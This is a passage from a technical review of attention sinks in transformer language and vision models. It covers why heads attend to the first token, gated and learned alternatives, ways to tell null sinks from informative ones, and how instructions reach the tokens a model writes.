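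StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones, and numbers tokens by their position in the cache instead of in the original text. It ran stably across 4 million tokens. It does not give the model a longer memory, because the cache drops everything between the first four tokens and the window.

### Over-mixing

The no-op account explains where spare attention goes, but not why so many heads have any to spare. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* proposes that idle heads protect the model from over-mixing. Attention averages vectors from different positions, and repeating this over many layers tends to make the vectors alike. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, every token's vector ends up close to the mean, and the model can no longer tell the tokens apart.

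A toy model shows how a sink would help keep tokens distinct. In it, each layer adds to every token's vector the mean of all the vectors, multiplied by $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of attention that goes to a first token with a value of zero. The mean then grows by a factor of $2-s$ per layer, while each token's difference from the mean stays the same. After 32 layers without a sink, the differences have shrunk relative to the mean by a factor of 4.3 billion. With $s=0.9$, the factor is only 21. Over 126 layers, the same sink gives a factor of 164,000, and reducing that to 21 would require a share of about 97.5%. Real models also have learned value maps, normalisation and feed-forward blocks, so the only result that carries over is that deeper models have more to gain from a strong sink.

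The paper derives a more general version from the sensitivity of token $j$'s final vector to a small change in token $i$'s input:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\|\;\le\; C^L\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

Each path takes one step per layer from token $i$ to token $j$, possibly through other tokens. The factor $\bar\alpha$ for a step is the attention weight between its two positions, summed over heads, with an extra term for the residual connection, and $C$ bounds how much any layer can amplify a change. A sink takes weight away from the steps between ordinary tokens, so it lowers the products of these factors. The number of paths grows with depth and text length, so large models and models trained on long contexts should have stronger sinks. However, the formula gives only an upper limit, and its derivation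 ignores how a changed token alters the attention weights.

The results matched both predictions. The researchers trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Almost no sinks formed at 128 tokens. Sinks were much more common at longer lengths, though all the models reached similar validation losses. To test the effect of model size, the researchers counted the heads in Llama 3.1 in which the first token's average weight exceeded 0.8.

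| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The last column is a share of heads, though the paper's introduction also describes it as a share of attention. The share of heads still implies that at least 63% of the largest model's attention goes to the first token. The trend fits the over-mixing account, but it would also appear if larger models had more specialised heads, each useful less often.

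The researchers tested this more directly in Google's Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and following the effect on the other tokens' vectors through the layers. When they removed the start token, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother. In a separate test, removing the start token also left the final layer's vectors closer to their mean, and this effect grew with prompt length. But removing the start token may damage Gemma in other ways, as it did the model trained with a start token always in first position, and that damage might make Gemma unstable for reasons unrelated to mixing.

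One head in Gemma's first layer illustrates the no-op. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in this head and the start token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

Sun and colleagues assign different roles to massive activations and sinks. Massive activations act globally because they produce a nearly constant vector, which any head can use like a set of fixed parameters. Sinks act locally, adjusting how much each head contributes at each position, and they let some heads specialise in nearby words.

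One possible explanation reconciles this emphasis on short-range work with the finding that long training contexts strengthen sinks. A head that tracks local sentence structure has to keep its attention away from irrelevant tokens, and a longer text contains more of them. Neither group's experiments test this explanation.

### When a sink is unavoidable

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that for one simple task a softmax model has no alternative to a sink. The task resembles what the apostrophe head does. Each input is a sequence of $L$ vectors. The first is a start token with no content, one randomly chosen position $j$ holds a trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens. Three coordinates mark which kind of token each vector is, and the others hold random content. The model must output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where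 it must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the start token:

$$y^{(j)}=\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j}x^{(k)},\qquad y^{(i)}=0\ \text{ for } i\neq j.$$

The loss is the largest error at any position on any possible input. The theorem for one layer holds for any $\varepsilon,\delta>0$, any length of at least four, vectors of at least five coordinates and any bounded probability density for the content. For each such choice there is a threshold $\eta>0$ such that every one-layer softmax model with a loss of at most $\eta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

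$$A_{i,1}\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i\neq j.$$

A model that does the task well enough must put almost all its attention on the start token at every position without a trigger.

The proof relies on a token's value vector being the same for every query that reads it. The start token can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value must be close to zero. Suppose the head gives substantial weight to ordinary tokens at some position without a trigger. The output there must still be almost zero, so the values of those tokens must also be close to zero. But the head uses the same values at the trigger. Take two such tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ in one content coordinate, and place each in turn between the start token and a trigger. The correct outputs differ by $\tfrac12(z-z')$, while the model's outputs barely differ, apart from the trigger's own contribution. So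 the model fails at the trigger, which contradicts the assumption of low loss.

The result is weaker for models with several layers. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over inputs whose trigger comes third or later, at least one layer must have a sink at some position that holds neither the start token nor the trigger. In Ran-Milo's experiments with a model of four layers and four heads per layer, one head gave the start token almost no attention while others had clear sinks. The multi-layer theorem covers stacks of single-head attention without residual connections or feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't show whether another part of a full language model could cancel a head's unwanted output.

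The theorem also does not extend to every kind of attention. The proof assumes that the weights on the tokens sum to at least some positive constant, and that adding a key never raises the weight of an existing one. ReLU attention breaks the first condition because it sets negative scores to zero and does not rescale the rest to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly and puts no attention on the start token at non-trigger positions. On sequences of 16 tokens, trained softmax models put nearly all their attention on the start token before and after the trigger, while trained ReLU models put almost none there.

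### A gate in place of a sink

A head can also keep softmax if something else can switch off its output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this in more than 30 model variants at Alibaba. Their best design multiplies each head's output by a gate:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here $Y$ is the weighted sum of the values, $X$ is the normalised vector of the attending token, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model applies the gate after the softmax and the weighted sum, but before the matrix that writes the result back to the residual stream. If the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the stream, whichever tokens it attended to.

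In a 15-billion-parameter model that uses about 2.5 billion parameters for each token, the gate cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer, it fell from 83% to 4%. Qiu and colleagues then varied the gate to see which of its properties mattered. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
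|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output, one score per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On each head's output, one score per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, same scores for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, scores independent of the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, scores never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

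The pattern fits Ran-Milo's proof. A gate on the output can suppress a token for one query and pass it for another, which a gate on the values cannot do because it depends on the token being read, not on the query. The output gate's scores must also be able to get close to zero. In the most successful version the average score was 0.116, and when scores could not fall below 0.5, the sink returned almost in full.

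Perplexity improved with every gate, but the table doesn't show that sinks had been hurting the model's performance. The gate shared by all heads left 30.1% of attention on the first token and still achieved 85% of the best gate's improvement. Even the version with a floor of 0.5 achieved nearly half. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinear step that a gate adds between two linear maps, which doesn't depend on removing the sink.

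These results also show that whether a model needs a sink can depend on its attention mechanism. Sun and colleagues report that designers can suppress sinks without harming language modelling. In their own models, gates that depended on the current token's vector almost eliminated the sinks with little increase in perplexity, while gates that depended only on position or on the token's identity left strong sinks in place. This doesn't conflict with Ran-Milo's theorem, which does not apply to gated attention. The theorem makes the sink necessary only if softmax attention has no other way to produce a zero.

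By contrast, when Sun and colleagues reduced sinks by shrinking the heads, without providing another outlet, prediction got worse, with perplexity rising from 10.1 to 10.7 even when total attention capacity was held fixed. Small heads may be worse for other reasons, so this result only weakly supports the theorem's relevance to real models. More sinks also don't always mean a better model. Doubling the training data raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 63.3% and lowered perplexity to 9.5. Keeping the learning rate high to the end of training also raised the ratio, to 56.8%, but perplexity worsened to 10.7.

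### Long contexts

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the gate helps with long inputs. They took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then extended the models' context length to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which adjusts the rotations in RoPE, and tested them on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks.

| Input length | No gate, before YaRN | Gate, before YaRN | No gate, after YaRN | Gate, after YaRN |
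|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Within the training length, the gate made almost no difference, so the sink apparently did little harm there. The gate's large advantage appeared only after YaRN, and it was already present at 32,000 tokens, a length both models had previously handled well. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that the ungated model uses its sink to regulate attention and that the sink adapts badly to the changed rotations. Testing one of the gates that leave the sink in place would help separate the sink's effect from the other benefits of gating.

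It is still unclear how the sink behaves at much longer contexts. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) discusses Kimi K3, a Chinese model with a one-million-token window. The model combines 24 layers of gated attention with 69 layers that keep a fixed-size memory instead of a growing cache. Kimi K3's technical report gives benchmark scores at that length but no measurements of the sink. Qiu and colleagues' results at 128,000 tokens are also benchmark scores, and their 4.8% figure comes from a model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens.

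Rizwan and colleagues ran their experiments on models with about a million parameters, trained on sequences of 96 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 768, so they do not measure a sink at a million tokens either, despite their title. They propose a protocol for doing so in Kimi K3, at seven lengths from 4,000 tokens to a million. They would count the problem as fixed if the first token gets less than 5% of attention at every length, and as not fixed if it gets more than 20% at any length.

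At that scale the gate result was inconclusive. The first token's share was 31.6% without a gate and 26.1% with one, a difference much smaller than the variation between three training runs of the ungated model, which gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. The average gate score was 0.686, so the gate stayed mostly open even after training. The measurements also show that raw shares are misleading when comparing sequences of different lengths. As the length grew from 96 to 768 tokens, the ungated model's share on the first token fell from 31.6% to 12.6%, but it rose from about 30 times to 97 times what an even split would give.

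Their clearest result came from changing the training objective. When the loss covered only the answer at the end of each sequence instead of every position, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, and the three runs differed by less than one percentage point. This supports the no-op account, since a harmless default is less necessary at positions whose output isn't scored. Accuracy on the retrieval task was about the same, 33.3% against 32.0%, but a model could reach 25% by repeating any value from the text. The models were doing so little retrieval that the comparison can't show that sinks are useless for retrieval.

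### Learned sinks

Designers can also keep the no-op inside softmax and give it a dedicated place. Xiao and colleagues compared two ways to do this by training three models with 160 million parameters each. One method adds 1 to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros. The other puts the same learned token at the start of every training text. They measured perplexity with a cache of 1,024 tokens and different numbers of initial tokens.

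| Model | No initial tokens | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Extra 1 in the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned first token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with the extra 1 still depended on the ordinary first tokens, while the model with a learned token depended only on that token and broke without it.

The difference may be how much the outlet's score can vary with the query. The extra 1 corresponds to a score of zero for every query, whereas a learned token has a key, so its score can rise when a head has no relevant token to attend to. This may also explain why Gu and colleagues' extra key fully replaced the first-token sink, while the gpt-oss outlet that Lai and colleagues tried did not.

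In the MiniMax team's pilot model, which had 10 billion parameters, the outlet did not consistently improve perplexity on agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools. The team dropped the outlet, along with a rule that had forced every query to select the first block of keys. The trained model still selected that block, even though its sparse attention allowed it to leave the block out.

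### Essential to the model, empty of instructions

StreamingLLM shows most clearly that a bright first-token stripe does not mean the model is attending to its instructions. If a chatbot uses it and the conversation outgrows the window, only the first few tokens of the system prompt stay in the cache, so the model can no longer attend to the rules in it. The stripe stays just as bright, and the text stays fluent. Four line breaks in place of those first tokens would work nearly as well, even though they contain no instructions.

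If a model stops following its instructions after the first token is removed, that is not evidence that the token carried them, because a model with a perplexity in the thousands cannot do anything else either. A fair test has to leave the sink in place and block attention to the instruction tokens.

The no-op account suggests that a stripe can appear where a head is not using an instruction, even though it seems to show the opposite. Like the apostrophe head, a head that applies a rule about dates would attend to the start token through most of an answer and to the rule only when a date came up. The first column of its map would be bright except at the tokens where the head was using the rule.

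## How to tell an empty stripe from one that carries information

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of stripe and propose a way to tell them apart. A null stripe, the kind the no-op account describes, falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero. A broadcast stripe falls on a token whose value vector is of ordinary size, so every token that attends to it receives a shared component.

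### Value length and rank

Suppose a head gives token $s$ at least $1-\varepsilon$ of every query's attention. Its output for query $i$ has a part that comes from $s$ and a remainder:

$$o_i=A_{i,s}\,v_s+\sum_{j\neq s}A_{i,j}\,v_j .$$

The remainder can't be longer than $\varepsilon V$, where $V$ is the length of the longest value vector. If the head is idle, its whole output is shorter than some small $\delta$, so the part from $s$ can't be longer than $\delta+\varepsilon V$. That part has a length of at least $(1-\varepsilon)\|v_s\|$, and therefore

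$$\|v_s\|\;\le\;\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If a head puts 95% of its attention on one token and its output is exactly zero, that token's value vector is at most 5.3% as long as the longest one. The first diagnostic therefore compares the length of the attended token's value vector with the lengths of the others. The bound weakens quickly for fainter stripes. At 50% attention it allows the vector to be as long as the longest one, so it rules nothing out, and Gu and colleagues counted stripes from 30%.

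The second diagnostic looks at all the queries together. Stack the outputs as the rows of a matrix $O$, and let $a$ be the column of attention weights under the stripe. Then $O\approx a\,v_s^{\top}$, with an error of at most $\varepsilon V$ in each row. Every row is nearly a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix is close to rank one. Fesser and colleagues measure this closeness with the stable rank,

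$$\mathrm{sr}(O)=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of $O$, which measure how strongly the rows vary along independent directions. The stable rank is 1 if all rows are parallel, and it rises as more directions matter.

In the following example, two queries each put 90% of their attention on the striped token and split the rest between token A, with value $(1,0)$, and token B, with value $(0,1)$.

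| | Weights on stripe, A, B | Update if the stripe's value is (0, 0) | Update if it is (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | (0.09, 0.01) | (0.63, 0.73) |
| Second query | 0.90, 0.01, 0.09 | (0.01, 0.09) | (0.55, 0.81) |
| Stable rank | | 1.64 | 1.003 |

With a value of zero, both updates are only 0.09 long and point in different directions. With a value of length 1, they are more than ten times as long and almost parallel. Rank alone would not be enough to tell the two cases apart, because if both queries put their remaining 10% of attention on token A, the updates in the zero-value case would also be parallel, though very short.

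A null stripe doesn't silence a head completely. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* rewrites the output of a head whose sink has a value of zero as

$$o_t=(1-A_{t,s})\sum_{j\neq s}\tilde A_{t,j}\,v_j ,$$

where $\tilde A$ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The attention on the sink works as a volume control, which the head can set differently at each token. Ran-Milo reproduces the attention maps of a head in Llama 2-7B that has varied patterns on code but collapses onto the first token on Wikipedia text. This fits the no-op account, though it rests on attention weights alone.

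A stripe can broadcast a value of ordinary size that contains no information about the input. For example, the value of a fixed start token is the same for every prompt, so a stripe at that token adds a fixed bias. Neither the length of the value nor the rank of the update can distinguish a constant broadcast from an informative one. Telling them apart requires an experiment that swaps values between inputs.

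### Swapping values in toy models

Fesser and colleagues first ran such experiments on small models they had trained on tasks that required one mechanism or the other. In the null task, a single head received 32 random vectors. It had to leave some unchanged by adding nothing to them, and reduce the others to zero by cancelling them. The first position held a fixed token that did not count towards the score. After training, queries that needed no update put 99.3% of their attention on this token, and the rest put 1.2% on it. Its value vector was 125 times shorter than an ordinary one.

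In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to find the vector that pointed furthest along a fixed direction, rotate it, and add the result to every position. This vector's position varied between inputs. Both layers learned to put more than 90% of their attention on it. The table shows the squared error after changes to the striped token. For the broadcast task, these changes were made in the second layer.

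| Change | Null task | Broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 |
| Value of the striped token in another input | 0.019 | 1.949 |
| Ordinary value from another input | 0.500 | 2.013 |
| Attention to the token removed | 0.144 | 2.269 |

The null stripe is harmless only because of the value stored there. Replacing it with an ordinary value ruined the output, because the same attention weights passed that value on at full strength.

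In the broadcast task, the model delivered the transplanted message despite the error of 1.949 in the third row. Measured against the correct answer for the other input's message, the error fell from 1.914 to 0.230. Transplanting an ordinary value from the other input produced no such improvement.

The first layer behaved differently. Setting the striped value to zero there raised the error to 4.365, even more than in the second layer, but transplanting a value from another input barely moved the output towards that input's message. The first-layer stripe was essential, yet its value did not carry the message that reached the output. A large drop in performance after deleting a stripe is therefore weak evidence about what the stripe carries.

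### Two clusters in vision models

The large-scale evidence for the two kinds of stripe comes from vision models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and usually adds a classification token, CLS, that represents the whole image. These models have no causal mask, so any token, even the first, can gather information from the entire image.

Fesser and colleagues plotted every sink in DINOv2-G, a large image model from Meta, by the relative length of its value and the stable rank of its update. The sinks fell into two clusters. Those in the first cluster were mostly in the early and middle layers and had values less than a fifth of the usual length, as expected of null stripes. Those in the second were mostly in the deeper layers and had values of normal length and updates of roughly rank one, as expected of broadcast stripes. The researchers also found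 both kinds in other vision models. In a version of DINOv2-G with registers (blank tokens that designers add to absorb sinks), the stripes moved to the registers, where most were null and a smaller group were broadcasts.

The researchers then changed the values and the attention in these trained models. For null stripes, setting the sink's value to zero or replacing it with the sink value from another image hardly changed the final patch vectors, while inserting an ordinary value or removing the attention changed them far more. For broadcast stripes, setting the value to zero was disruptive, so the shared vector mattered. But replacing it with the sink value from another image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value, so most of what these stripes broadcast was the same for every image. They are therefore closer to a learned bias than to a summary of the picture.

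A further experiment shows that removing null stripes can increase the number of broadcast stripes. Fesser and colleagues trained one image model with the output gate of Qiu and colleagues and one without it, then counted heads in which at least 90% of queries gave at least half their attention to the same token. Out of 368 heads, the ordinary model had on average 0.25 null stripes and 0.09 broadcast stripes per image, while the gated model had no null stripes and 3.80 broadcast stripes. Under a stricter rule, which requires every query to attend to the token, the ordinary model had almost no null stripes, so only the rise in broadcasts holds under both rules. If language models behave similarly, a stripe in a gated model is more likely to be a broadcast than a stripe in an ordinary model.

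### What language models show

The closest equivalent in language models is an experiment in an appendix of *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*. It set the first token's value vector to zero in two Qwen3 models and left the attention weights unchanged. One version did this in every head, and another only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average.

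| Score | No change | Zeroed in strong-sink heads | Zeroed in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 75.42 | 75.46 | 50.27 |
| Qwen3-8B, average of nine tests | 70.36 | 70.38 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 79.05 | 79.05 | 74.67 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of nine tests | 66.91 | 67.09 | 65.90 |

The middle column is good evidence that the strongest first-token stripes in these models are null. The last column includes a 25-point drop on MMLU, which seems too large for the paper to call negligible. In Qwen3-8B, the first token's value evidently has some effect in heads with fainter stripes. But the model did not lose information from the rest of the prompt. Sok and colleagues similarly note that a model may need the start token even if it can do without many of the heads that attend to it most.

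A short value may not be empty. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied models that take video, audio and text together. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sink's value was much shorter than other tokens' values, but they argue that it still works as a shared bias. They removed heads one at a time and tested whether sound misled the model about what was visible. Removing a head that gave the sink 76% of its attention raised the score by 0.88%, while removing one that gave it 78% lowered the score by 3.43%. The brightness of a stripe therefore doesn't predict whether a head can be removed without harm. These results don't show that the sink's value caused the difference, because each head also gave more than a fifth of its attention to other tokens.

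They also zeroed the largest coordinate of the sink's key, which removed most of the attention to the sink and lowered accuracy on one video benchmark from 65.79% to 61.31%. We would expect a loss under the no-op account too. A third experiment tested the role of the value more directly. Turning the head outputs of all other tokens slightly towards the sink's value vector raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three tests. So the direction of a value vector can matter even when the vector is short, but the gains were small.

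*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that uses the strength of sinks to detect false statements. Its only input was attention maps, yet it relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors. This suggests that the more informative sinks are also the ones with longer value vectors. The finding is a correlation, since the study did not intervene on the values.

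### Sinks that tag the tokens after them

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a function they call "catch, tag, release" for sinks that appear later in a text. A sink catches the attention of the tokens after it, the head adds the sink's value to each of them as a tag, and later layers use the tag to pick out those tokens.

Their simplest case is a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. It represents a number $x$ as $(x,-1)$ and the separator as $(0,-s)$ with a large $s$. For the sequence 5, separator, 2, 4, with $s=40$, the vectors change as follows.

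| Token | Input | After the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5, −1) | (5, 0) |
| Separator | (0, −40) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 39) |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 39) |

The first layer scores tokens by the dot product of their vectors. The 2 and the 4 each score 40 with the separator and at most 21 with anything else, so nearly all their attention goes to the separator. The value map drops the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second, so the separator's value is $(0,40)$, and adding it to the 2 and the 4 gives each a tag of 39. The 5 can attend only to itself, which adds $(0,1)$ and gives it a tag of 0. The second layer scores each token by multiplying its tag by the last token's tag. The 2 and the 4 score 1,521 and the others score zero, so attention splits evenly between the 2 and the 4, and the output is their average, 3.

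The separator's value vector contains none of the numbers, so the stripe conveys a token's position in the sequence rather than the meaning of any other token. In a chat prompt, a delimiter could likewise mark the tokens of the user's turn without passing on any of the system prompt's content.

The construction proves that attention layers can work this way, but not that they must, although the first version of the paper says that simple tasks require the mechanism. The abstract of the revised version, *Attention Sinks*, says only that the mechanism can solve such a task and that it emerges in training.

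Zhang and colleagues examined a real model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, each with its own group of later tokens attending to it. When they projected the head's outputs onto the outputs' main directions of variation, the tokens clustered by sink, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17. This evidence is observational, and it is somewhat at odds with Sun and colleagues' finding that normalisation makes sink tokens nearly identical, because such sinks should leave nearly identical tags. A projection of this kind can make small differences look large, which may explain the clusters.

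In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues intervened on the tags indirectly, by removing half the weights of Phi-3 Medium with three pruning methods. Only one method, OATS, is designed to preserve the low-rank part of the weight matrices, which they hold responsible for sinks. Without worked examples in the prompt, all three pruned models did about equally well on MMLU. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model did better than the other two, which would be expected if tags help to separate one example from the next. But pruning changes much more than the tags. The revised version adds evidence from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, that tags carry information such as whether a statement is true. Probes can show that information is present at a position, but not that later layers use it.

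### Stripes on words and sentences that matter

In 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues proposed in *Label Words are Anchors* that the label words in a few-shot prompt (for instance "positive" after a sample film review) collect information from their examples in the early layers, and that the last position gets this information from them in the later layers. They traced this flow by multiplying attention weights by gradients, then tested it by blocking label words from attending to the text before them. This did far more harm in the first few layers than in the last few. Unlike a start token, a label word comes after the text it represents, so its value can contain information about that text.

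*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern over whole sentences in reasoning models. The researchers averaged attention by sentence and found a small set of "receiver heads", in which later sentences keep attending to the same few earlier ones. Those earlier sentences tended to set out a plan or recheck a result rather than do routine calculation. The researchers identified the heads from attention weights alone. In a separate experiment, they blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. This shows which sentences affect later predictions, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the receiver heads' stripes, because attention was blocked in every head at once.

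An informative token doesn't need a stripe. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the first word a reasoning model writes, which comes well after the start token. Models that begin with "Okay" tend to write much longer reasoning than models that begin with "First". Liu and colleagues took existing reasoning traces, changed only this word, kept the next 199 tokens fixed and let the model continue. In the smallest of three models, replacing an opening word typical of long reasoning with "First" cut the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 525, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.9%.

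The 10% of positions where the choice of first word most affected the next-token prediction accounted for 69% to 82% of the total effect on predictions. Blocking attention to the first word at the most sensitive positions closed 51% to 96% of the gap in length between the two openings. Blocking it at every third position closed less of the gap, even though it affected more positions. The word had a lasting effect through attention at a few sensitive positions, which would appear on a map as scattered bright points. Testing whether an instruction works the same way requires intervening on the instruction tokens themselves.

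### Putting the prompt into the start token

In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tried to make the first-token stripe informative in vision-language models. They first found that the start token's vector was nearly identical across different inputs in two Qwen models, as expected from the causal mask. They then lifted the mask for the start token alone, in one layer, while the model processed the prompt. This let the start token attend to the image, the question and the instructions, and every later token could attend to the result.

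The start token then became specific to its prompt. Zhu and colleagues could match its vector to the right prompt among 500 up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, where chance is 0.2%. Average accuracy on four text benchmarks rose from 56.2% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 60.9% with the intervention in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 68.0% to 70.8% in Gemma-3-12B. They chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a held-out tenth of the questions. The intervention shows that a start token can be made to carry information about its prompt, but it doesn't show what the token carries in an unmodified model.

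Yoo and colleagues tried something similar but lifted the mask from the layer where the sink first appears. The sink's vectors barely changed, and accuracy on one benchmark went from 70.91% to 71.08%. A likely reason is that the massive activation was already in place by then, so whatever attention added was tiny beside it.

Once the start token carried the prompt, it received less attention. Its share fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B, and nearly all of this went to the question and instruction tokens. In the Gemma vision-language models, most of the attention it lost went to the image. The extra attention to the prompt can't fully explain the better answers, though, because Llama-3.1-8B gained more over the best competing method than Qwen3-VL did, even though its start token's share fell by only 2 points.

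## How a model reads its instructions while it writes

An instruction can affect an answer only if its content reaches the positions where the model writes. If all these positions attended strongly to the instruction tokens, the attention map would show stripes running from the prompt through the whole answer. There is little evidence of such stripes on ordinary instruction words. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) examines an instruction of about 1,850 tokens that an automatic prompt optimiser produced for a labelling task. At three layers, attention from one later position fell mainly on the task statement at the start and the format rule at the end, with very little on the label criteria in between. One position is only one row of the map, so this doesn't show whether other rows favour the same tokens. Some of the attention at the start may also have gone to an attention sink.

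The model did use the instruction, though. When the researchers blocked access to it, accuracy fell slightly below that of the optimiser's starting prompt.

### Direct and indirect routes

On the direct route, the position about to produce a token attends to the instruction itself. On the indirect route, another token, called a relay, attends to the instruction in an early layer and keeps part of its content. The position about to produce a token then attends to the relay. Because of the causal mask, relays must come after the instruction, so they can be at the end of the prompt, in the user's question or in the part of the answer already written.

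An instruction can have a large influence on the writing position while receiving little direct attention from it, because another token can relay the instruction's content. Suppose the writing position gives 0.04 of its attention to the instruction and 0.30 to the full stop after it, and in an earlier layer the full stop gave 0.60 of its own attention to the instruction. The direct route then has a weight of 0.04, while the relay has a weight of 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. In a real model, value matrices and feed-forward blocks change these proportions.

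*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes relays in models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. The researchers blocked the last position from attending to the question in every layer. The question's content could still reach that position through the relays, because the punctuation and the answer prompt after the question had absorbed some of it in the early layers. The experiment therefore measures only what direct reading adds to the information from relays. The researchers also blocked the relays, but those results were less clean, and the paper treats them only as supporting evidence.

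If a model reasons before it answers, its written reasoning can also relay the instruction to the answer. *CASE* (2026) proves that if no answer token can attend to any instruction token, in any layer or head, the instruction can affect the answer only through the reasoning and earlier answer tokens. This follows because only attention moves information between positions. For example, a model could note in its reasoning that the answer must be in French, then answer in French without attending to the instruction again.

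*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) looked for a relay at the end of the instruction. The team used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and eight simple tasks, such as naming an animal's typical colour. Each prompt was an instruction followed by a query. They ran a model on the full prompt and saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token, which was always a full stop or a colon. Then they ran the model on the query alone, with a filler token in front, and replaced the filler's vector in one or two layers with the saved one.

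The correct answer moved up in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Replacing the vector in two layers at once raised it more than the two single-layer replacements combined. The model had therefore stored a summary of the instruction at a punctuation mark before it reached the query. A second analysis traced paths of high attention to the answer. In most tasks, the last token of the instruction had the most useful paths. In a task with a two-sentence instruction, the full stop after the first sentence, which already stated the whole task, had more.

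This seems to conflict with the finding that normalisation makes full stops nearly identical once they have massive activations. Both findings can be true if these full stops never became sinks, or if later tokens read the digest in layers before the massive activations appeared. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why raw attention mass misleads

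Adding up the attention weights on all of a system prompt's tokens can overstate how much attention a model pays to the instructions. When the prompt is at the start of the input, the sum usually includes the first token and several delimiters. Suppose one head's attention mass on the system prompt is 0.60, of which 0.50 goes to the first token and 0.06 to delimiters. That leaves 0.04 for the words that state the task. The second column shows the same head later in the answer.

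| Part of the system prompt | Early in the answer | Later in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Delimiters | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Words that state the task | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The total rises slightly while attention to the task words halves. Someone who tracked only the total would conclude that the model was attending to its instructions as much as before.

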